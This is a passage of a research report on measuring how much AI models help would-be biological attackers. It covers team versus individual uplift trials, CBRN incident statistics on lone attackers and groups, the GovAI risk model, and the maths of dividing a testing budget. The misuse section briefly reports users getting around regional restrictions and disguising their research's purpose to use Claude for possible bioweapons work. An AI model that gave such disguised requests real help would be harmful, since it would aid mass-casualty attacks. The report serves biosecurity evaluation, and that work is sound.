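These remedies reduce the number of teams needed by roughly 20% to 50%, but none makes a four-team control arm adequate. A tester who can afford only a dozen teams would do better to use one scenario and one AI model, with six teams in each arm, than to copy RAND's four scenarios and two models. The result would apply to fewer situations but be less uncertain.

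### When members receive separate scores

RAND gave each team one score. Other exercises could score members separately, for example by giving each person a different laboratory task or a test at the end. This yields more data, but less than the same number of people working alone. To compensate, the tester multiplies the sample size an individual trial would need by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is again the team size and *ρ* is the correlation between teammates' scores.

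In the earlier example, an individual trial needs 75 people per arm to detect a rise in the success rate from 20% to 41%. With teams of three and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.4, so a team exercise needs 105 people per arm, or 35 teams. Pairs, which Meta has used, would need 90 people per arm, and teams of six would need 150.

The correlation is hard to guess in advance. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most values lie between 0 and 0.20, and *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives a typical range of 0.01 to 0.10 for teaching programs. Those figures come from students who share a class or a program. People who spend seven weeks on a joint plan probably influence each other much more, so a tester who used a value from education would recruit too few teams. *Principles and Guidelines*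 recommends publishing the observed correlation, which would give later testers a measured value to use.

Scoring members separately also shifts the measurement to how much each one can do, while a group's danger depends on what its members achieve together. A team can succeed because one member solves the hardest problem, even if the others learn nothing. For a safety decision, the joint result should usually be the main outcome, with individual scores helping to explain it.

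### What teams reveal that individuals cannot

A team exercise can test whether AI replaces a missing specialist. In RAND's third scenario, the two crimson cells, which had AI but little knowledge of biology, averaged 1.69, while the regular team with only the internet scored 3.57. In that one comparison, a 2023 model did not make up for the missing expertise. A proper test would need many teams with and without a biologist, and some of each kind would have AI while others would not. Such a test would show whether AI helps incomplete teams more than complete ones, which a trial of people working alone could not show.

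AI may also change how teams divide their effort. In the second scenario, the team with LLM A found a way around some of the harder biology and concentrated on operations. It scored 4.75 for operations, compared with 3.25 for the internet-only team, and scored only a quarter of a point lower on biology. In the third scenario, the LLM A team also focused on operations and scored 1.5 points higher there than the internet-only team, but it scored only 1.25 on biology, three points lower, so its overall plan was worse. Across the four scenarios, teams with LLM A scored 0.88 points higher on operations (*P* = 0.14) and 0.50 points lower on biology (*P* = 0.68). Neither difference was significant, but the pattern is a reason to score the parts of a plan separately as well as together.

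People working in a group can also check each other's information. Several RAND teams used the internet to verify what the AI had told them, and one said it had to do more fact-checking the longer it used the model. Another team thought the model had "maybe slowed us down" and that the time spent on verification might have canceled out the benefit. RAND suggested that teams using LLM B may have scored lower because they missed errors or because they spent too long looking for them.

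Checking did not always work. The LLM B team in the first scenario said it had obtained the information it needed from the model, but its plan scored lowest of the twelve. User satisfaction is therefore poor evidence of uplift, even when three people have had the chance to notice a problem.

RAND's debriefs and chat records cannot show how much of this came from teamwork, because people working alone also check facts and lose time to bad answers. Detailed records of how team members share work and correct each other would help, even in an exercise too small to measure uplift precisely.

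### Why there are so few team exercises

Newer team exercises are hard to find. Gupta and colleagues list ten earlier uplift studies from 2023 to 2026, and only RAND's randomly assigned teams. Another study on the list, a 2023 classroom exercise, had about three groups of students but no control arm. The large 2026 studies on the list, including Amazon's, tested individuals.

In his METR post, Righetti explains why studies of expert teams developing new weapons would be much harder to run than the Active Site trial. Experts are harder to recruit, and success is harder to define when the task is original research, because assessors have no established procedure to compare the work with. Research that could help attackers also needs closer oversight. He thinks testers can overcome these problems but should start piloting such studies now, since the methods will take several attempts to get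 right.

Most of these difficulties come from using experts and a new task, and only partly from teamwork. A tester could avoid many of them by studying teams of students on an established laboratory task. The tester would learn little about well-funded groups of scientists, but would get a first estimate of how much scores vary between teams and how strongly teammates' scores are correlated. Active Site's tasks would be a natural choice because results for people working alone are already public.

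Recruitment may remain the biggest obstacle for expert exercises. A legal researcher told Paskov and colleagues that practicing lawyers' time was too expensive, so the study used law students. RAND could draw on its own staff and a partner organization's, but it still had only four control teams. Detecting a one-point effect with the plain design would take 84 such people, each available for up to two full working weeks.

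## How attacks divide between lone attackers and groups

Groups are behind most recorded incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. But lone attackers account for more than a third of recorded attempts with biological weapons and for most of the purely criminal cases. Testers can therefore justify very different splits between lone attackers and groups, depending on which incidents they consider relevant.

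### What the incident records show

Biological attacks are very rare. Mouton and colleagues counted 36 among the 209,706 incidents in the Global Terrorism Database, a public record of incidents since 1970. That is 0.017%, although their report gives 0.0001%. Even if the attacker were known in all 36 cases, sampling error alone would leave the share of attacks by lone attackers uncertain by up to about 14 percentage points either way.

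START, a terrorism research center at the University of Maryland, keeps a larger and more detailed database of CBRN incidents. It covers ideologically motivated attackers and includes failed and abandoned plots. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced the database under its earlier name, when it had 517 events from 1990 to 2017. *Breaking taboos*, an article on insurgents' use of CBRN weapons, counts 224 of those as actual uses. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) puts the total at 593 events up to 2024, of which 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. Only 28 of the 284 were biological, and all of those since 2011 used toxins.

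Formal groups were responsible for 64% of the 593 events, individuals for 14% and small independent cells for 8%. In the remaining 14%, the type of attacker is unknown.

These shares are a poor guide to biological attacks. About 77% of the events involved chemicals, and at least 43% of the attacks took place during an active insurgency, where armed groups sometimes used chemicals as military weapons. A few groups also account for many of the events. For example, Chinese authorities attributed 22 events in 1998 to a single group, and these are much weaker evidence about future attackers than 22 events by different groups would be.

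*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) counts the biological cases separately. Righetti wrote the report for GovAI, an AI policy research organization, and it is independent of the Active Site trial. In the version of the database he used, individuals made 82 of the 581 attempts to obtain a CBRN weapon (14%). They made 48 of the 130 biological attempts (37%), but only 8% of the other 451.

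In his counts, individuals obtained a weapon in 26% of their attempts, compared with 48% for everyone else. For biological weapons, the rates were almost the same, at 21% for individuals (10 of 48) and 20% for everyone else (16 of 82). The historical advantage of groups therefore seems to come mainly from chemical weapons, though 26 successes with biological weapons are too few to rule out a real difference there.

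START's main database leaves out most crimes without an ideological motive. Binder describes a separate pilot database of 71 such crimes, mostly from 2014 to 2023. Individuals committed 87% of them, and 29 involved biological agents, all toxins. These cases matter even though the motive was personal. In START's records of people who pursued or used CBRN weapons, 12 individual attackers carried out plots that killed at least five people, killing 203 in total. All 12 had criminal motives, and only one was known to have an advanced education.

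The records probably miss many lone attackers. START uses only public sources, and a person who tries something at home and gives up may leave no trace. Some experts told Righetti that attempts involving one toxin in the United States exceed ten a year, while public reports suggest about one every three years. He also cites research in which lone attackers were arrested an average of 1,900 days after their first preparations, compared with 370 days for terrorist groups. Governments may also keep some group plots secret, so the size of the error is unknown.

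Lone attackers have also become more prominent in some other kinds of terrorism. Righetti cites a study that found jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, about half of them by people inspired by a group but not connected to one. These attackers mostly used simpler weapons, so the trend may not apply to biological attacks.

### How the definition changes the share

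Counts of "lone" attackers can include cells as well as individuals. START's *CBRN terrorism by non-state actors* classes both individuals and unaffiliated cells as lone actors, and attributes 14% of 458 cases from 1990 to 2011 to them. Binder's report counts cells separately, defining them as typically two to nine people who share an ideology but are not under a larger organization's direct control. Together, individuals and cells account for 22% of its events up to 2024.

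| Incidents counted | Number | Individuals | Individuals and small cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideological CBRN events, 1990–2024 | 593 | 14% | 22% |
| The same events, if the attacker type is known | about 512 | 16% | 25% |
| Biological attempts only | 130 | 37% | not available |
| Criminal CBRN events, mostly 2014–2023 | 71 | 87% | not available |

Righetti uses "lone wolf" for up to five people not directed by a terrorist organization or a state. Three friends planning an attack on their own would count as a lone wolf, even though RAND used teams of three to represent organizations. The line between one person and several is more useful for dividing a testing budget, because an individual trial cannot measure the effects of teamwork.

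Group size is also different from skill. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) discusses a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that most of the biosecurity experts it interviewed worried more about sophisticated attackers than about novices. But the article's example of a dangerous attacker is a disgruntled virology postdoc, who could easily act alone. The experts' view therefore supports testing skilled people but only weakly supports testing teams.

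### From shares to risk weights

A tester who counts only cases that closely match the feared attack will have few left. Righetti, for instance, found about two cases in 30 years in which someone with a science or engineering degree might have pursued an epidemic weapon.

Suppose a tester finds ten relevant incidents, eight of them by lone attackers. With a flat prior, which treats every share from 0% to 100% as equally likely, the estimated share of attacks by lone attackers is (8 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 75%, with a 90% range of about 53% to 92%. The 130 biological attempts give a much narrower range, about 30% to 44%, but many of them have little in common with a mass-casualty attack. Neither range accounts for missing reports or changes in who attacks.

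The next step is to combine the shares with harm. If groups make a share *g* of attempts and a successful group attack does *h* times as much harm as a successful lone attack, the groups' risk weight is:

*gh* / (*gh* + 1 − *g*)

If groups make 25% of attempts and each of their attempts does five times the harm of a lone attacker's, they account for 1.25 / (1.25 + 0.75), or 62.5%, of the risk weight. The table shows how this share changes with the two inputs. The first row uses the record of biological attempts and counts everyone except individuals as a group. The other rows use the low, middle and high estimates from the illustration.

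| Lone attackers' share of attempts | Groups' risk weight, equal harm | Groups do 5 times the harm | Groups do 10 times the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 63% | 89% | 94% |
| 53% | 47% | 82% | 90% |
| 75% | 25% | 62.5% | 77% |
| 92% | 8% | 30% | 47% |

Biological terrorism has killed far too few people to show whether groups do more damage than lone attackers, so past attacks are little help in choosing *h*. According to a review that Righetti cites, it killed nine people from 1970 to 2019, five of them in the 2001 anthrax letter attacks. The suspect in those attacks is a single researcher at a US government laboratory.

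The type of weapon is a better guide. With a non-contagious agent, the harm depends heavily on how much the attackers can make and how well they spread it, so a group with money and staff could do many times more damage than one person. A contagious virus spreads by itself, so the number of people who release it matters much less. Righetti uses the same estimate of deaths for all attackers in his model, though he notes that more sophisticated attackers might build deadlier viruses. A tester might start with a harm ratio near one for epidemics and use five or ten for weapons whose effect depends on scale.

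Risk weights leave out the chance that an attempt succeeds, because AI may change that chance. Multiplying an attacker type's weight by its uplift in percentage points gives its relative contribution to the added harm. If uplift is expressed as a ratio, such as a doubling, the calculation also needs the baseline success rate.

### The GovAI model

Righetti's model estimates the yearly risk that a lone wolf, in his broad sense, causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. It multiplies six numbers:

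- the number of people with a given education and enough money for the equipment;
- the share who could make a known virus in a laboratory;
- the share of those who would also overcome practical obstacles, such as screening of their orders and detection by the police;
- the share of capable people who would try in a given year;
- the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, which he puts at 20%;
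- the number of deaths if it does, for which his central estimate is 2.5 million.

He estimates the first four separately for people with PhDs in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else. The table gives his estimates before and after AI help. The last row is calculated from the others.

| | Biology PhDs | STEM bachelors | Everyone else |
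|---|---|---|---|
| People with the money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a known virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
| Would overcome practical obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try each year, per million capable people | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Share of the total risk | 76% → 21% | 20% → 61% | 3% → 18% |

Righetti's summary tables label the third row as the share who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped", but his detailed section defines it as the share who succeed. Only the second meaning fits the published totals. Before AI help, the first three rows give about 19,500 capable PhDs, 52,000 STEM bachelors and 26,000 others, for a total of 97,500, which is close to the 89,000 Righetti gets from simulations. A reader who followed the label and multiplied by the remaining 35% or 74% would get about 232,000.

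Multiplying the number of capable people by the share who would try gives a 0.77% chance of an attack each year. One in five of those attacks would cause an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.15%, which matches Righetti's estimate. In his simulations, expected deaths are about 2,000 a year, with a 90% range of 146 to 35,000. Multiplying his central estimates gives about 3,800. The two figures differ because the simulations also account for the uncertainty in each number.

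The "after" figures describe a hypothetical AI model that passes two tests. In a randomized trial, it raises the share of people with STEM bachelor's degrees who can make an influenza virus by ten percentage points. It also helps people write attack plans that score an average of 7 on RAND's nine-point scale. Righetti estimates that, without further safeguards, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise to 1.05% and the expected deaths to 14,000. Part of the increase comes from his assumption that more people without PhDs would try if AI made success more likely. If AI could also help find more dangerous viruses, his estimate of expected deaths rises to 52,000.

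These numbers are very uncertain. The 90% range for the yearly chance of an epidemic after AI help runs from 0.15% to almost 13%. Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimates rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. Those estimates are close to Righetti's own, but the reviewers had read a draft of his reasoning first, so they were not an independent check.

Righetti studies lone attackers first because he expects AI to make the most difference to people who would fail today. He cites an earlier expert assessment that gave novices a 0–5% chance of success, skilled individuals 55–75% and somewhat capable groups 40–50%. If groups can already succeed about half the time, AI can at most roughly double their success rate. But it could still add tens of percentage points, and each point matters more if groups do more harm. Righetti also quotes a researcher who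 considers small ideological organizations the most relevant attackers. His argument is a good reason to test novices early, but not to spend most of the budget on them.

The model has no estimate for larger groups, so it cannot show how attacks divide between lone attackers and groups. It also counts individuals one at a time, although its definition of a lone wolf allows five people. It would count a biologist, an engineer and someone with money as three separate people, rather than as a team that combines their strengths. A tester could add estimates for groups, starting with the number of hostile organizations and their members' skills.

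### Why fewer obstacles favor lone attackers

Righetti's model builds partly on a 2020 paper by Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson. *Who Should We Fear More* treats a biological attack as a chain of steps, all of which the attacker has to complete. Powerful attackers are rare but more likely to complete each step. When the chain is long, a successful attack is likely to be the work of a powerful person or organization, even though weaker attackers are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weaker attackers can quickly become the main danger.

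If AI removes steps from an attack, lone attackers can replace groups as the source of most successful attacks. As an invented example, suppose there are 100 lone attackers for every group, and that a lone attacker has a 30% chance of completing each step while a group has a 90% chance. A group is then three times as likely to complete one step and 243 times as likely to complete five, so groups would be responsible for about 71% of successful attacks. If AI removed two of the five steps for everyone, a group would be only 27 times as likely to succeed, and lone attackers would be responsible for about 79%.

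Righetti's estimates show the same reversal. Biology PhDs account for about three quarters of the risk before AI help but only a fifth afterward, because there are so many more people without PhDs. A tester who relied on past successful attacks could therefore underestimate novices as they became more dangerous. But Sandberg and Nelson also found that the hardest step limits attackers most, so AI that helps only with the easier steps would change little, and the reversal might not occur.

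### What Anthropic's misuse cases add

Data on how people actually misuse AI are another possible guide, besides decades of old incidents. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases of possible biological misuse. All five involved researchers, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. McPhillips reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that users got around regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work. In one case, the proposed research was affiliated with a military research institute, according to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*.

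These cases support concern about trained people with institutional backing, but they do not show that the researchers intended an attack, since the same work can serve medicine or defense. Five cases would be too few to estimate the mix of attackers even if Anthropic had chosen them at random.

The rest of the report shows that lone users are hard to tell from groups. One subscriber, probably an independent consultant, used Anthropic's model Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. In a Russian drone project, nine accounts belonged to one small team. Counting accounts would therefore be a poor way to count lone attackers. A weapons cell in Yemen ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. A lone attacker could do the same and get some of the benefits of a team.

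The cases are also a biased sample of misuse. Anthropic says they are the most notable and novel activity it has found and "aren't typical misuse". A novice who asks a few crude questions and gives up after a refusal is unlikely to appear in such a report. Anthropic also can't see people who use another company's model or run an open-weight model on their own computers.

Detection adds another bias, because a company has more chances to notice a long project. Suppose each session of misuse has a 2% chance of being caught. Someone who stops after five sessions has about a 10% chance of being caught, while a group that needs 100 sessions has about an 87% chance. If lone users were 90% of the people and groups misusing the model, they would be only about half of those caught.

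Skill can have the opposite effect. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* warns that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. The most capable groups may therefore be missing from the sample, along with the least persistent novices. Testers who don't know how strong each effect is cannot correct for them, or even tell whether the published cases overstate the share of groups.

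Anthropic could make its data more useful by reviewing a random sample of flagged biology conversations, including those that ended in a refusal, and publishing how many seemed to involve one person, several people or an institution. Until a company does this, testers can use the misuse cases to design realistic scenarios, such as a trained researcher hiding a project's purpose, but should not use them to set the assumed shares of lone attackers and groups.

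## How much AI is expected to help each type of attacker

To turn risk weights into an estimate of the risk that AI adds, a tester needs to know how much AI changes each attacker type's chance of success. Nobody can measure that for real attacks, so testers rely on experiments with biology questions, laboratory work and office tasks. Some show large gains for people working alone, but none shows whether lone attackers or groups would gain more.

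### Percentage points, ratios and odds

For each attacker type, uplift is the chance of success with AI minus the chance with only the internet. Raising the chance from 1% to 3% triples it but adds only 2 percentage points, or 20 more successes per 1,000 attempts. Raising it from 30% to 40% increases it by a third but adds 10 points, or 100 more successes per 1,000 attempts.

Ratios are useful for a single attacker type, but they are misleading for comparing types that start with different chances of success. The harm AI adds through each type depends on that type's risk weight multiplied by its uplift in percentage points. If lone attackers gain 2 points and groups gain 10, lone attackers would need more than 83% of the risk weight for AI to add more harm through them than through groups.

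Odds ratios also need careful reading. The rise from 30% to 40% multiplies the odds of success by 1.56 but the chance of success by only 1.33. A reader who mistakes an odds ratio for a ratio of chances will overestimate the gain.

### Novices on computer-based biology tasks

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues report a large gain for people working alone. The researchers, mostly from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organization SecureBio, tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems that required no lab work.

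Ten participants had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy. They answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and each usually did one coding task in one arm. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those in the control arm could search the web but had to avoid AI, including the AI summaries in search results. Those in the AI arm could consult several 2025 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and compare their answers.

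Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17% with AI, an uplift of about 12 percentage points and a ratio of about 3.4. Zhang and colleagues describe the AI arm as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

The AI arm did better than the control arm on seven of the eight sets. On a virology troubleshooting test, the control arm scored 5%, the AI arm 28% and human experts 22%. On questions about human pathogens, the scores were 10%, 41% and 31%, in the same order. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The exception was a molecular biology test, where experts scored 33% and novices with AI 25%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI or ask colleagues, so their scores don't measure how much AI would help an expert or how well a group of experts would do.

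AI models working alone often did better still. They scored 49% on the molecular biology test, about twice the score of novices using AI. On LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, the models scored 61% and the novices using AI scored 42%. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, so some of the gap probably came from people overruling good advice. A user who copied the model's answers might have gained more than the average novice using AI did. Novices with AI beat the best model on one very hard general exam, 28% to 21%, but a few participants had found some of its questions online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

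AI helped on every set except a long virology design problem, where the control arm scored 58% and the AI arm 53%. Both arms had received the published paper behind the problem. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI did not help because participants only had to read the paper instead of searching the literature, although they also left out part of the instructions by mistake and some models refused to help. If their explanation is right, a group with a specialist who already knows the literature would gain less from AI than a novice who has to find it.

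The 12-point average may not apply to other novices. Only ten people answered the written and multiple-choice questions, and some participants had experience with testing or prompting AI models. The average also covers only one part of an attacker's work. Suppose a project requires a correct design followed by laboratory work that succeeds 20% of the time. If AI raises the chance of a correct design from 5% to 17% but doesn't help with the laboratory work, the chance of completing the project rises from 1% to 3.4%. Both chances increase by a factor of 3.4, but the uplift is 12 percentage points for the design and 2.4 for the whole project.

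### One person or two, with and without AI

Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, describe an experiment with the design a tester would want, although it was about consumer products. They randomly assigned professionals at Procter & Gamble to work alone or in pairs, and with or without an AI tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one technical researcher and one person from the commercial side. Everyone spent a day developing a proposal for a real business problem, and experts scored the proposals without knowing which condition each came from.

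The table uses the later journal version of *The Cybernetic Teammate*, which covers 791 people and 550 proposals. It gives average proposal quality in standard deviations above or below the average for people working alone without AI.

| Condition | Proposals | Average quality | Share of proposals in the overall top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, no AI | 154 | 0 | 5.8% |
| Pair, no AI | 115 | +0.24 | 9.5% |
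| One person with AI | 155 | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Pair with AI | 126 | +0.39 | 15.0% |

Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that AI raised the average quality of work by 0.37 standard deviations for people working alone (*P* < 0.01), but by only about 0.15 for pairs (*P* = 0.24). Compared with one person without AI, one person with AI spent 16.4% less time and a pair with AI spent 12.7% less. The researchers suggest that roughly 60% of the quality gain for people working alone came from AI doing what a human teammate would otherwise do, though they call this split indicative.

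The experiment does not establish that people working alone gained more than pairs. Based on the published standard errors, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two gains runs from about −0.10 to +0.55 standard deviations (*P* ≈ 0.17). An experiment would need about four times as many participants, or roughly 3,300, to have 80% power to detect a difference as large as the one observed.

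The pattern appears to reverse among the best proposals. AI raised the share of proposals in the top tenth by 1.9 percentage points for people working alone and by 5.5 for pairs, although neither gain was statistically significant. An attack plan has to be very good to work at all, so a tester may care more about the best plans than about the average one.

AI's benefit also varied with experience. Among people working alone, AI added 0.43 standard deviations for those who regularly developed products and 0.32 for those who did not. Among pairs, it added about 0.09 if at least one member regularly developed products and 0.31 if neither did. These subgroups are small, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. But the results for pairs fit the idea that AI helps a team most when the team lacks an expert.

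Product development can stand in for part of attack planning because, as in RAND's exercise, participants combined technical and practical knowledge in a written plan that experts judged. But the participants were experienced professionals, most pairs were strangers working remotely, and the task took one day. They did not have to buy materials, work in a laboratory or keep a secret. Human teammates could also be more valuable to attackers than to product developers, because a single technical error can ruin an attack plan, while a product proposal can still succeed with a weak detail. When participants chose which of their own five ideas to develop, pairs without AI picked the best one about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for individuals and pairs with AI.

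Based on this experiment, AI and teammates may partly replace each other in written planning. The effect sizes are much less likely to carry over, and the experiment provides no evidence about laboratory work. If the effect sizes did carry over, an individual trial would need about 115 people per arm to detect the gain for people working alone, and a team exercise would need about 730 teams per arm to detect the gain for pairs.

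### Skilled groups or lone novices

Some people expect skilled attackers and groups to become dangerous first because they have less left to learn. In the assessment Righetti cites, experts already gave somewhat capable groups close to an even chance of success. A group with equipment, money and laboratory experience may need help with only one or two problems. Skilled people can also ask more precise questions and notice more of the wrong answers. In a 2024 OpenAI test of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, accuracy on a ten-point scale was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 for the biologists and 0.25 points higher for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

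Others expect lone novices to gain the most because they lack the most, including teammates to ask for help. Zhang and colleagues' results support this view for questions that people can answer at a computer. Brent and McKelvey go further and conclude that AI models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Novices also far outnumber experts, as in the GovAI model, but their number should be counted in the risk weight. Counting it again as uplift would exaggerate the case for testing novices.

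Both views can be right, at different levels of AI capability. Suppose a novice starts with a 1% chance of success and a group with a 40% chance, and AI multiplies the odds of success by the same factor for both.

| AI multiplies the odds by | Novice's chance of success | Group's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% (+3 points) | 73% (+33 points) |
| 20 | 17% (+16 points) | 93% (+53 points) |
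| 150 | 60% (+59 points) | 99% (+59 points) |
| 400 | 80% (+79 points) | 99.6% (+60 points) |

Under these assumptions, modest help from AI raises the group's chance of success by many more percentage points than the novice's, because the novice still fails most attempts. The novice gains more than the group only when AI multiplies the odds of success by about 150, and by then the group has almost no room to improve.

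AI may not help novices and groups equally. If a group already gets much of the same advice from its members, its odds should rise by less. Suppose AI's effect on a group's log-odds is only 40% as large as its effect on a novice's, which is roughly the ratio of its effect on pairs to its effect on individuals at Procter & Gamble. When AI multiplies the novice's odds by 20, it then multiplies the group's by about 3.3. The group's chance of success rises from 40% to 69%, a gain of 29 points, while the novice gains 16. Even if AI replaces some of the benefits of teamwork, groups can gain more points because they start with a higher chance of success.

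The conclusion changes if groups are already very likely to succeed or if something other than a lack of knowledge stops them. A group with a 95% chance of success can gain at most 5 percentage points. A group that fails because the police infiltrate it may gain nothing from better biology advice. A tester should estimate the baseline success rate for each attacker type and ask what usually causes failure before guessing how much AI would help.

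Because a group can be unskilled and a lone attacker can be an expert, it is safer to make separate estimates for lone novices, lone experts, groups of novices and groups that include experts. AI could help groups of novices a great deal and groups with experts very little, and an average across all groups would hide the difference.

### Why the published studies cannot settle the dispute

The main studies have little in common, as the table shows, so it is hard to compare lone attackers with groups by comparing the results of individual trials with those of team exercises.

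| Study | Participants | Task and outcome | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Novices working alone | Laboratory work, share completing three core tasks | Mid-2025 | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | Novices working alone | Biology problems on a computer, accuracy | 2025 | About 17% with AI, 5% without |
| Mouton and colleagues | Teams of three researchers | Written attack plans, expert score from 1 to 9 | Mid-2023 | 0.22 points lower with AI |
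| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | Professionals alone and in pairs | Product proposals, expert score | GPT-4, in 2024 | +0.37 standard deviations alone, +0.15 in pairs |

The differences in skill, task and model could explain the gap between the second and third rows just as well as whether people worked alone or in teams. Those two rows alone are therefore not enough to conclude that AI greatly helps individuals and does nothing for teams.

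The first two rows show how much the task alone might matter. Both studies tested novices working alone, using models released at about the same time. AI more than tripled accuracy on computer-based problems but did not increase the share of people who completed the laboratory sequence. If two studies of individuals can differ this much, a gap between an individual trial and a team exercise is very weak evidence about the effect of teamwork.

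Converting the results into standard deviations would not make them comparable, because the size of a standard deviation depends on how much scores vary in each study. A one-point gain in plan quality equals about 1.1 standard deviations if scores vary as much as they did in RAND's exercise. If the teams were more alike and the standard deviation were 0.5, the same gain would equal 2 standard deviations, and the same help from AI would look nearly twice as large.

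OpenAI's 2024 test comes closer to a fair comparison of skill levels, because experts and students did the same tasks. But they all worked alone, so the test doesn't measure how much a group would gain. The Procter & Gamble experiment compares individuals with pairs, but on a task far from biology. A study of novices and experts working both alone and in teams on a security-relevant task could settle the question. Judging by the Procter & Gamble results, it would probably need thousands of participants unless the differences were much larger than in that experiment.

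Until someone runs such a study, testers must rely on judgment for at least part of the estimate. They can make that judgment easier to check by asking forecasters for each attacker type's probability of success at a precisely described task, once with AI and once without. If asked only "how much would AI help?", some forecasters may answer with a ratio and others with a difference.

### How quickly an estimate goes out of date

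People drew opposite lessons from the Active Site trial. Some thought it confirmed that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how people acquire only through practice. Others thought the models of mid-2025 were not good enough. If lack of practice is the main obstacle, people with laboratory experience will keep their advantage as models improve, but novices could catch up quickly if the main obstacle is bad advice from the models.

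Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND tested these explanations against the participants' notebooks and AI transcripts. They looked at the DNA assembly task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method before starting the laboratory work. Of the 77 people in the AI arm, 60 requested materials, and 56 were recorded as requesting the right ones. Many of those 56 had asked for several pieces and later used the wrong combination, which left 33 with the right pieces in their last attempt. Of those, 29 also used the right method, and 12 succeeded.

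Hands-on work therefore looks less difficult than it did at first. Twelve successes would be a 21% success rate among 56 people, but the rate is 41% among the 29 who chose correctly. Still, both stages stopped people, since 31 went wrong before the hands-on work and another 17 failed despite choosing correctly.

The models have since become better at helping with the steps before laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues found that AI advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. The 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled participants, and they answered poorly written questions much better.

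As a rough calculation, if better advice had led all 60 people who requested materials to the right pieces and method, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people (32% of the AI arm) would have completed the task, compared with 18% of the control arm. The estimated uplift on this task would have changed from −3 points to +14 without any improvement in people's laboratory skills. The +14 figure is probably too high, because the 29 people who chose correctly despite flawed advice may have been more careful than the rest. But even half the improvement would have produced an uplift of about 5 points.

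Findings of little or no uplift go out of date faster than findings of large uplift. If a 2025 model helped novices, later models probably help at least as much, unless their safeguards have improved. But a tester cannot assume that a 2026 model will not help just because a 2025 model did not. The Active Site trial ended in August 2025, but its results did not come out until February 2026. METR (2026) expects later trials to take less time to prepare because researchers have learned how to run them, but new models will probably still arrive faster than new trials.

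Testers can check an old estimate without repeating the whole study. They could put the participants' original questions to each new model, have experts grade the answers, and recalculate how many participants would have received good advice. This would miss the follow-up questions participants would have asked after a better answer, but it could show that the main cause of an earlier null result had disappeared.

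Standard benchmarks are a less reliable check. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many biology tasks no longer provide useful information about models' abilities. Recent models improved mainly on the difficult tasks, which the researchers consider more relevant to real-world risks. A tester who tracked only the easier tasks could see scores barely change while models became more useful to an attacker.

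Better models may also change which attackers gain most. Novices are the least able to spot wrong advice or phrase a question well, so they should benefit most when models make fewer mistakes and understand vague requests. Experts and groups could already correct some of those mistakes themselves. An estimate from 2025 could therefore be too low for every attacker type, especially lone novices. Testers should record the model and date behind each type's estimate and update the estimates separately, because scaling them all by the same factor would preserve a ranking that may no longer hold.

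## A formula for dividing the budget

A tester who has risk weights for lone attackers and groups can estimate the added risk by multiplying each type's uplift by its weight and adding the results. Survey statisticians solved an equivalent problem about a century ago, and their formula gives the division of the budget that makes this estimate most precise. The formula is a good starting point, but fixed costs can make it better to run only one design, and the most precise estimate is not always the most useful for a decision.

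### The most precise split

Let *w* be an attacker type's risk weight and *u* its uplift, with L for lone attackers and G for groups:

added risk = *w*<sub>L</sub>*u*<sub>L</sub> + *w*<sub>G</sub>*u*<sub>G</sub>

An individual trial estimates the first uplift and a team exercise the second. Call each participant or team a unit. Suppose a design has *n* units, half of them with AI, and that *s* is the standard deviation of results within each arm. The variance of the estimated uplift is then 4*s*²/*n*, and the variance of the estimated added risk is:

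4 × (*w*<sub>L</sub>²*s*<sub>L</sub>² / *n*<sub>L</sub> + *w*<sub>G</sub>²*s*<sub>G</sub>² / *n*<sub>G</sub>)

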